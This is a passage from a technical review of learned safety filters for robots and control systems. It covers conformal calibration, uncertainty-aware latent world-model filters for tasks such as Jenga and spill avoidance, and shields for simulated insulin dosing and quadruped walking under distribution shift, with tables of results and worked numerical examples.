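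If the ensemble's 50 test drives, two of which had violations, were used as this data, the mean would be 94%, and the probability of a safe drive would be at least 88% with 95% confidence. Unlike the 6% limit on individual states, this bound covers entire drives under the final filter. The proof sets α from the number of violations observed, which is a weakness because the standard conformal guarantee requires α to be fixed beforehand. The 88% doesn't depend on this step, since the classical confidence interval for a proportion gives the same figure.

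This test doesn't require any violations, but showing a very low failure rate takes thousands of drives. The test also measures the filter's safety without improving it. If the designer changes the threshold in response to the result, or the task policy keeps learning, the result no longer applies and the designer has to repeat the drives.

Choosing a new threshold from the filtered runs is harder, because the quantile rule needs a fair sample of unsafe cases. In a simulator, the designer can copy the state before each refusal and run the refused action to see what happens. On a real robot, the designer sees only the unsafe actions that the critic allowed, all of which had predicted risks below the current threshold. Calibrating on these alone would lower the threshold every time, whether or not the surroundings had changed. Letting a random sample of refused actions go ahead would fix the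 bias but cause more accidents.

Deglurkar and colleagues reduce the number of tests by testing states where the critic is most likely to be wrong, usually near the boundary of the safe set. In a simulated drone race, they update the estimated boundary after each test, so they can correct its shape as well as move the threshold. Because each choice of test depends on earlier results, the tests are not exchangeable. They therefore keep a separate set of about 100 randomly chosen states to calibrate their estimate of where the errors are, and combine it with a different kind of statistical bound.

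Their guarantee covers both misses and false alarms, but it is fairly loose. The upper bound on the share of states the set misclassifies was about 10% when two of the race's 12 state variables could vary, and 21% when four could. An earlier method that only moves the threshold guaranteed at most 5% in both cases, but its bound counts only unsafe states that the set wrongly includes.

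## Hazards absent from training: latent safety filters

A designer can't calibrate a threshold on a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, studied this problem with a robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. The tower can collapse in many ways, and the training data will include only a few. Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats an outcome as a failure whenever its model can't predict that outcome reliably.

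### Learning safety from predicted outcomes

A world model is a network that learns to predict what a robot will observe next. Its encoder compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state z. Its dynamics model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The dynamics model can simulate a long run without moving the robot by taking its own predictions as input. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but doesn't match reality, and warns that an early error grows as it passes through the later stages.

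In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used a world model to train a reachability critic for failures that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. A classifier learns from labelled images to output a margin ℓ(z), which is negative after a failure. The critic then learns from simulated runs using Fisac and colleagues' equation, but with the next state predicted by the world model. Negative critic values mean danger, and a recovery policy takes over when the task policy's action would lead to a value near or below zero.

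Latent safety filters work well when the data cover the task. In a simulation of a car with one obstacle, a critic that used images wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A critic that received the car's true position wrongly rated 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. On a real robot arm, the filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15, and three of those four runs lost only one sweet. The world model had learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills.

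All the training bags were red Skittles bags. The filter also prevented spills from green and purple ones, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the dynamics model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They conclude that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a designer specify a new failure at run time with an image, but the world model presumably must still be able to predict that failure.

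### How a missing hazard looks safe

Seo and colleagues trained their Jenga model on 720 recordings: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movement without contact. Suppose the arm pushes a block sideways in a way that no recording includes. The real tower would collapse, but the dynamics model may predict a latent state familiar from its training data, such as a standing tower. If the classifier gives that state a margin of 0.8, the critic learns that the push is safe, and more simulated runs would repeat the mistake.

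Seo and colleagues show this with a car that has to avoid two regions, one of which is missing from the data. When the world model simulated a drive into the missing region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. Such errors can also weaken protection against known hazards, because the critic searches for the highest-value action and may treat an impossible jump as an escape.

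### Counting unpredictable transitions as failures

UNISafe adds an ensemble of small networks, five for the robot arms and ten for the car. Each network predicts the world model's next latent state as a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance. The uncertainty u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, it reduces to

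$$u = -\log\frac{1 + e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}.$$

If the means are 1 apart, u is 0.69 when σ is 0.2, but only 0.03 when σ is 2. So u is high only when the difference between the means is large compared with the noise that the networks predict.

The ensemble evaluates the latent state together with the action. In the car example, the predicted state after the jump looks familiar, and only the transition is strange.

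Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by applying the conformal rule to familiar runs. They find the 90th percentile of the uncertainty values in each of 30 held-out Jenga runs, then take the 28th smallest of these percentiles. With at least 90% probability, the filter will flag no more than 10% of the transitions in a new familiar run. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because the researchers have no examples of those. Kim and colleagues could limit misses in their spill study because they had recorded spills.

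The critic then learns from a new margin,

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\right\},$$

where κ is a positive constant. If κ is 1, ε is 0.5 and u is 1.2, the margin of the supposedly standing tower falls from 0.8 to −0.7.

### Avoiding unfamiliar states in advance

An ordinary novelty detector raises an alarm only when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation or one step away, which may be too late. Suppose a hard pull makes the tower sway. The recordings include swaying towers, so the pull causes no alarm. But every action from there leads to movements that the model can't predict, so UNISafe's critic gives the swaying tower a negative value and the filter blocks the pull.

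This is the main argument for combining uncertainty with reachability, but the experiments don't isolate its effect because none of the baselines checks only whether the next transition is unfamiliar.

### A car whose safe states are known

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car whose safe states they could calculate exactly. They trained it on 1,000 safe drives, so the data contained no failures. They also replaced UNISafe's uncertainty measure with several alternatives, each with its own calibrated threshold.

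| Uncertainty measure | Misses | False alarms | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | 4.9% | 6.9% | 96.7% |
| Spread of the ensemble's means | 2.8% | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| Ensemble inside the world model | 2.4% | 15.4% | 92.5% |
| Largest predicted noise | 11.9% | 21.5% | 79.0% |
| Rarity of state and action | 12.3% | 1.9% | 76.9% |
| Rarity of state alone | 43.8% | 0.7% | 64.0% |

A detector that uses the predicted state but not the action missed nearly half of the unsafe states (last row). The two simpler ensemble measures missed fewer unsafe states than UNISafe but raised more false alarms.

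The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it by 0.3 increased misses from 5% to 56%, and lowering it by 0.3 doubled false alarms to 15%. Calibration produced a good threshold here, even though it used no information about misses.

In a second test, the car had to avoid an obstacle that appeared in a few recordings. The data combined 1,000 expert drives that stayed out of danger with 50 random ones. The earlier latent filter, called LatentSafe in these comparisons, missed 30% of unsafe states, while UNISafe missed 5%. From 181 difficult starting states, LatentSafe kept the car safe 63% of the time and UNISafe 82%. Over all roughly 10,000 safe starting states, however, the rates were 98% for LatentSafe and 97% for UNISafe.

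UNISafe's advantage over LatentSafe disappeared as the data improved. Without any random drives, LatentSafe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, and UNISafe's was 0.84. With 500 random drives, both scored 0.97.

### Pulling a block from a stack

In the next experiment, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of three while keeping the top one on the stack. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 safe and unsafe runs and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. "Model error" is the world model's average loss on a run, so a high value means the run was hard to predict.

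| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 59 |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 51 |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 52 |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 47 |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 60 |
| UNISafe, spread of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 39 |
| UNISafe, largest noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 41 |
| UNISafe, rarity | 66% | 24% | 10% | 41 |
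| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 43 |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe. The version that used the spread of the means failed slightly less often than UNISafe, though the difference could be due to chance, and it left 28% of runs unfinished. UNISafe's more elaborate measure mainly avoids unnecessary interventions, but UNISafe still overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for LatentSafe.

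CQL and COMBO use conservative penalties without measuring uncertainty, and COMBO prevented no failures overall. Seo and colleagues point out that such penalties bias the critic's values, so zero no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones. They had to use held-out data to choose a new threshold for both methods.

The test was repeated with other task policies and with blocks of varying size, weight and friction. The diffusion policy imitates 200 safe demonstrations. LOMPO learns from recorded data and loses reward for uncertain actions.

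| Task policy | Failures, no filter | LatentSafe | UNISafe | Unfinished with UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, varied blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Diffusion | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Diffusion, varied blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |
| LOMPO | 63% | – | 26% | 33% |
| LOMPO, varied blocks | 95% | – | 36% | 23% |

LatentSafe made failures more common with the diffusion policy, probably because its recovery policy chose actions whose outcomes the world model mispredicted. LOMPO's high failure rates suggest that adding an uncertainty penalty to the reward isn't enough, since a large task reward can outweigh the penalty.

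### The real Jenga tower

On the real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. LatentSafe's rate was this high even though the team gave it a stricter threshold, 0.2 instead of 0.05, to compensate for its inflated values. UNISafe intervened more than twice as often as LatentSafe. The average model error was 28 with UNISafe and 33 with LatentSafe, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

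The drop in collapses is large, but the replays measure only misses, not false alarms, because every replay would have ended in a collapse without a filter. A filter that froze the arm at the start would have had a 0% collapse rate. In a separate demonstration, a person steering the arm could still tilt and pull out blocks with UNISafe switched on, but the paper gives no success rate. It also doesn't report whether the 50 replayed failures were among the 90 used for training, so we can't tell how many of these hazards were new to the model.

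### When the networks agree on the wrong answer

An ensemble detects only errors on which its members differ, and members trained on the same data share many errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe on a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and was no higher inside the zone than outside it. All the networks had learned the normal speed, so their predictions matched.

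Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different problem in the type of world model that UNISafe uses. They simulated 50-step runs on four control tasks and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones. When a run started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the prediction error kept growing. The simulated runs seemed to drift back towards familiar latent states, although the paper describes its plots of this drift as observations rather than definitive findings.

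UNISafe is partly protected against this drift. Its critic learns from the worst margin along a run, so one flagged transition makes the value negative, even if disagreement falls afterwards. But if disagreement on the first unfamiliar transition stays below the threshold, later transitions may look normal.

Cao and Bansal propose measuring the world model's error directly. At each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next observation. It then uses the lowest value among all latent states within a certain distance of the new prediction. Adaptive conformal inference increases this distance after large errors. In the slippery zone, the filter intervened early enough to avoid the obstacle.

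They also compared the filters in 480 replayed runs on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin. UNISafe prevented many failures when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of its dustpan, but it responded too weakly when the world model received delayed images. In that test, the best earlier filter prevented half as many failures as the new method.

Those filters included ACoFi, which is designed to adjust its switching threshold during use (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*). It compares the critic's value with the bootstrapped target for that value. In the slippery zone, the same wrong world model produced both, so they matched even as the car approached the obstacle.

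A filter based on observed prediction errors can respond only after an error occurs. This works in the slippery zone, where the car is too fast for several steps before it hits anything. The filter wouldn't help if the first wrong prediction were the one about the collapsing tower. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and lacks a formal safety guarantee.

Random disturbances are another gap. Seo and colleagues note that their critic is based on the expected outcome rather than the worst one. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of existing latent filters and adds disturbances to the latent dynamics.

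### When novelty is harmless

UNISafe treats unpredictable outcomes as dangerous, but many are harmless. When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block in one Jenga demonstration, the disagreement stayed below the threshold and the arm kept working. In the car experiments, though, the area outside the map was safe but missing from the data. The researchers used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there and prevent false alarms. A robot with only a camera wouldn't have this information.

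Cao and Bansal found that harmless novelty can also make a robot stall. Their simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the world model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters but often left the task unfinished. It kept classifying states as unfamiliar and switching to the recovery policy until the arm stopped making progress.

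Better uncertainty estimates can't remove every false alarm, because the encoder may discard the information that separates safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells and calculating the "overlap", the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 300 of 1,000 safe transitions are in such cells, the overlap is 30%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 300 to catch every recorded hazard. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, but not between states with identical latents.

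Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a visual navigation task, all calibrated to the same miss rate. The first trained a classifier on an existing world model, the second included the safety labels in the world model's training, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

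### When every action is unfamiliar

UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. If someone moves the robot or changes the scene, there may be no familiar state within reach. Seo and colleagues therefore have the robot stop and ask for help if the recovery policy's own action is too uncertain. In their Jenga examples, the arm stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. Stopping is reasonable while the tower is standing, but it won't prevent a collapse that has already started. Seo and colleagues don't report how often the arm stopped unnecessarily or too late.

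The penalty can also make the recovery policy choose certain failure over an uncertain escape. For example, the earlier robot is heading for the ledge too fast to brake and has never swerved at this speed. If braking leads to a familiar fall with a margin of −0.5 and uncertainty gives swerving a margin of −0.7, the policy will brake, even if swerving would have worked. The stopping rule doesn't apply, because the model predicts the result of braking with little uncertainty.

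## New patients and changed dynamics

A familiar action can become dangerous without any new hazard when the environment responds to it differently. The insulin dose that brings one patient's blood glucose back to normal can push another patient's dangerously low. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe learning algorithms on this kind of shift.

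### One training patient and nine new ones

The simulator builds on an established family of glucose models from the universities of Virginia and Padua. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, which the simulated patient doesn't always accept. The agent observes glucose readings, active insulin and recent meals, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rate.

The patients have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one, and each of these three types includes children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine groups, Kwon and colleagues trained every algorithm on a single patient and tested the resulting policy on nine others. The main measure is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Another measure, a risk index, rises when glucose is too low or too high.

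| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
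| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The study gives a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patient but neither on the new patients. Their time in range fell by an average of 10.4 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. PCPO had no such gap, but only because it controlled glucose badly for every patient.

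Training on one patient is a severe test because the training includes no variation between patients. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients are scarce. A policy trained on fifty patients might lose much less. The test runs also lasted seven days, compared with one day in training. If the training patient's figures come from one-day runs, the longer test runs may explain part of the gap.

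### Whether the policy or its critic failed

These results describe the policies, which no longer consult a cost critic once training ends.

Suppose a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL in the training patient and by 60 in a new one. At 300 mg/dL, the policy recommends four units, which would lower the training patient's glucose to 180 but the new patient's to 60. A cost critic that learned from the training patient might rate the dose as safe for the new one, in which case both the policy and the critic are wrong. Or the critic might have learned to recognise a strong reaction from recent readings and correctly predict a high cost, but the policy would still recommend four units.

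The study measured glucose outcomes, not the critics' errors, so it can't distinguish these cases. Measuring those errors would require comparing each critic's predictions for the new patients with the safety costs that followed. The gap shows that policies trained under a safety constraint can become unsafe on new patients, but it is only indirect evidence about safety critics.

### Forecasting glucose before each dose

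Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter, which they call a shield, that doesn't use the cost critics either. It pairs each of the policy's most probable insulin doses with every available meal size and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. The forecasting model has learned several typical patterns of change and fits a mixture of them to the patient's recent readings.

The shield makes an action less probable if the glucose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL (10 above the clinical limit) or rises above an upper threshold. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates without using a forecast. It does nothing when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small forecast errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

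The paper's summary reports gains in time in range of 13–14% for strong algorithms such as PPO-Lag and CPO. These gains are in percentage points and apply only to type 2 patients with a pump. In that group, time in range with PPO-Lag rose from 78.8% to 92.95%, a relative increase of 18%.

| Patients | CPO | PPO-Lag | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.7 | +8.1 | +4.5 |
| Type 2 with pump | +13.5 | +14.2 | +7.8 |
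| Type 2 without pump | +5.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |

The shield increased time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. Averaged over the three types, CPO gained 7.8 points and PPO-Lag 8.9, slightly less than each had lost on new patients. But the shield might help the training patient too, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from correcting for the shift. Glucose also became more variable in five combinations, most clearly in type 2 patients without a pump, with three of the algorithms.

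A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended meals that pushed it up again. The forecasting shield only adjusts the probabilities of actions that the policy proposes, so it helped little when the policy was as poor as PCPO's.

Kwon and colleagues prove that an action the shield permits keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL with at least the probability that the forecast is no more than 10 mg/dL too high. The theorem assumes accurate forecasts for the new patient, but the shift may make them less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that an unannounced meal or sudden stress can also make the forecasts wrong. In addition, the implemented shield gives risky actions a finite penalty instead of blocking them, so the policy can still choose one.

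### Inferring friction and mass from recent motion

Three other methods are meant to keep predictions useful when a robot's task or surroundings change. All three were tested only in simulation, as was the diabetes work. Minjae Kwon and Lu Feng also worked on two of the three, so much of the evidence comes from one group.

The most direct approach is to work out what has changed. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, studied robots whose gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction vary between episodes. The robot can't observe these values, so it estimates their combined effect from its recent transitions. The prediction for the next state is a weighted sum of k learned functions:

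$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions g<sub>i</sub> stay fixed after training. The robot uses least squares to find the weights b<sub>i</sub> that best fit its recent transitions, which is fast because it doesn't require retraining a network.

Suppose one function describes a dry floor, where braking removes 1 m/s of speed every second, and another describes ice, where it removes only 0.2 m/s. Both predict that the speed stays the same when the robot drives steadily, so data from steady driving shows only that their weights add up to 1. If braking then removes 0.6 m/s every second, both weights must be 0.5. At 1 m/s, the robot needs 0.83 metres to stop instead of the 0.5 metres it needs on a dry floor. Learned functions rarely have such a simple meaning, but their weights are calculated the same way.

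The weights are also an input to the policy, and the shield uses them to check candidate actions near a hazard. The shield predicts one or two steps ahead, calculates the distance to the hazard, and subtracts a margin for prediction error. An action with a predicted distance of 0.10 metres passes if the margin is 0.06 metres but fails if it is 0.12.

Adaptive conformal prediction sets this margin from the differences between predicted and actual states, so it doesn't need accidents to learn from.

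Kwon and colleagues drew the physical parameters from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. For the out-of-distribution tests, they drew them from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. The full method combined high reward with few violations on all four types of task. The competing algorithms generally achieved only one of the two, even though they received the true parameter values. So knowing the new friction isn't enough if the policy has never learned how to act on it, whereas a shield can apply that knowledge to each action directly.

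The main comparison doesn't include a shield with a fixed model of the dynamics, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from inference. The shield also calculates danger from known obstacle positions, so it doesn't have to learn what is dangerous. A forecast of one or two steps is too short for a robot that needs ten steps to brake.

The theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where δ is the rate at which prediction errors exceed the margin and ε̄ depends on how often the shield has a safe action to choose. The experiments set δ to 2%, which gives a limit of 2% if ε̄ is 0 and 11.8% if ε̄ is 0.1. The theorem restricts ε̄ only to between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound allows every step to be unsafe.

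### Taking the highest of four cost predictions

A designer can instead leave the critic as it is and make its predictions more pessimistic. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* does this for agents that adapt to a new task from a record of their earlier episodes, without changing any network weights. The cost critics also take this record as input, so the method combines inference with pessimism.

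The shield takes the highest prediction from four cost critics and compares it with the remaining cost budget. An action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget by 2 keeps e<sup>−2</sup>, or 14%, of its usual weight when the agent chooses. However, the published algorithm first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task. If the budget is 5 and the critics predict costs of 2, 3, 4 and 7, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the budget to 7.5. The shield then doesn't penalise the action, so the multiplier cancels the caution added by using the highest prediction.

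The tests changed the task more than the physics. In three environments, goals and hazards were mostly near the centre of the map in training and mostly near the edge in testing, and the agent could not see either. In the other two, robots had to run at new target speeds from the same range as in training.

The paper includes a test of the critics themselves. A cautious cost critic should satisfy

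$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \ge c + \gamma\,\min_{a'}\hat{Q}(s',a'),$$

where c is the cost of the current step and s′ is the next state according to a learned model. If the left side is smaller, the critic's estimate is too low to cover the current cost and its own prediction of what follows. The table compares the average of the four critics with the highest of them. The shortfalls are in each critic's own cost units, so they aren't comparable between environments.

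| Environment | Steps that satisfy the condition: average, highest | Mean shortfall: average, highest |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 66.7%, 72.2% | 169, 67 |
| Point robot | 93.2%, 89.8% | 0.05, 0.25 |
| Car | 78.6%, 89.8% | 11.0, 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8%, 70.5% | 0.26, 0.39 |
| Ant | 88.6%, 89.9% | 1.09, 0.72 |

Taking the highest prediction helped in three environments and hurt slightly in two. It can hurt because it raises both sides of the condition. Suppose the average prediction is 4 for the current state and 3 for the next, while the highest is 5 and 6. If the step has no cost and γ is close to 1, the average satisfies the condition and the highest doesn't.

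The test doesn't settle whether pessimism reduced underestimation. The highest prediction is never below the average, so using it reduces any underestimate by the average at least a little. But the test compares the critic's predictions with its own later predictions, not with the costs that followed. A critic that always predicted zero, or always predicted 100, would pass on every step without a cost.

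The whole agent mostly performed well. On the Ant task, average cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and reward rose by 31% compared with the same type of agent without the shield. On HalfCheetah, cost fell by 81% but reward fell by 39%. The model also predicted the next state least accurately there, with an error about five times as large as in any other environment. The researchers suggest that this made the shield too cautious.

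### Shoves, rough ground and a false alarm

In the quadruped study by Ju and colleagues, a simulated robot learned to walk on flat ground with randomised masses and joint properties. The tests added noise to its actions or applied sudden pushes, on both flat and uneven ground. The full method kept the robot walking more often than the same training without a filter or with a filter based on one-step conditions. Its advantage was largest when disturbances were frequent.

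Their filter can use two kinds of critic. A state-only critic rates how safe a state is, so the filter needs a physics model to predict which state each action will lead to. A state-action critic rates the action directly and learns from outcomes in the randomised simulations. When the ground is rough or something shoves the robot, the physics model predicts the wrong next state, so the state-only critic rates a state that doesn't occur.

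Ju and colleagues show this in an episode on uneven ground with strong shoves. Around steps 175 to 190, the predicted safety of the next state dropped to about 0.5, but the same critic's output stayed close to 1 when it evaluated the state the robot actually reached. Disagreement among the ensemble's members spiked at the same time, and the filter made corrections the robot apparently didn't need.

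Disagreement alone can cause such an alarm, because the filter relies on the most pessimistic 40% of its critics. If five critics give safety scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.60 and 0.40, their average is 0.77, but the filter uses 0.50, the average of the two lowest. In this episode, however, Ju and colleagues blame the physics model for the false drop, which only coincides with the spike in disagreement. The value near 1 also comes from the critic, so it isn't an independent measure of safety. The same mismatch could hide a real danger if the model predicted a safer state than the one the robot reached.

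The state-action critic did better under shoves, while the state-only critic did better when action noise was frequent, probably because a critic that takes the action as an input is more sensitive to noise in that action.

Ju and colleagues also measured the state-action critic's errors. It missed 8% of unsafe episodes on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground, while false alarms went from 7% to 6%, so the critic became less safe on uneven ground without becoming more cautious. These figures should be treated with caution because the paper also reports an accuracy of only about 60% for the same tests. If the critic misses 8% of unsafe episodes and raises false alarms on 7% of safe ones, its accuracy should be above 90%.

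### Why inference can beat extra pessimism

None of these studies compares inference with added pessimism in the same system, so the case for inference rests partly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The two patients from the earlier example show why inference can be better. At 300 mg/dL, the patient whose glucose falls by 30 per unit needs at least four units to get down to 180. The patient whose glucose falls by 60 per unit can take at most 3.8 units without dropping below 70. No dose is safe for both, so a shield that allows for either patient has to refuse every dose. Once the shield has inferred the patient's sensitivity, it can choose a safe dose.

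Extra pessimism reduces the space the robot can use on the platform. Suppose the robot needs half a metre to stop on a dry floor and 1.5 metres on a wet one, and the platform is 4 metres wide with a ledge on both sides. A filter that always assumes a wet floor restricts the robot to the middle metre, while one that detects a dry floor lets it use the middle 3 metres. If rain lengthens the stopping distance to 1.8 metres, the pessimistic filter no longer leaves enough room to stop, but a filter that infers the stopping distance could still get it right. Extra pessimism can also make false alarms persist.

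Inference works less well when the change is of a type the model never learned. The adaptive shielding tests by Kwon and colleagues varied the same five parameters as in training, though with more extreme values. If a damaged wheel pulls the robot to the left, no mixture of dry and icy braking will predict the turn. Least squares still gives the best available weights, so the problem shows up only in the prediction errors. The conformal margin grows in response to these errors and the filter becomes more conservative, though possibly too late to prevent a fall.

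Inference also needs an informative history. A robot that has not braked since the rain began has no data on how well its brakes work in the wet. If the floor is dry except for the last metre before the ledge, the robot's history is misleading, because its brakes worked well at every recent stop. In the Q-Barrier study, the point robot and the car incurred more cost than the unshielded agent in their first few episodes, when they had little history to learn from.

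A robot can sometimes gather the missing evidence by braking briefly in the middle of the platform before it approaches the ledge. This is harder in medicine, where a test dose can harm the patient. Kwon and colleagues point out that ethical constraints rule out retraining a policy on patients by trial and error.
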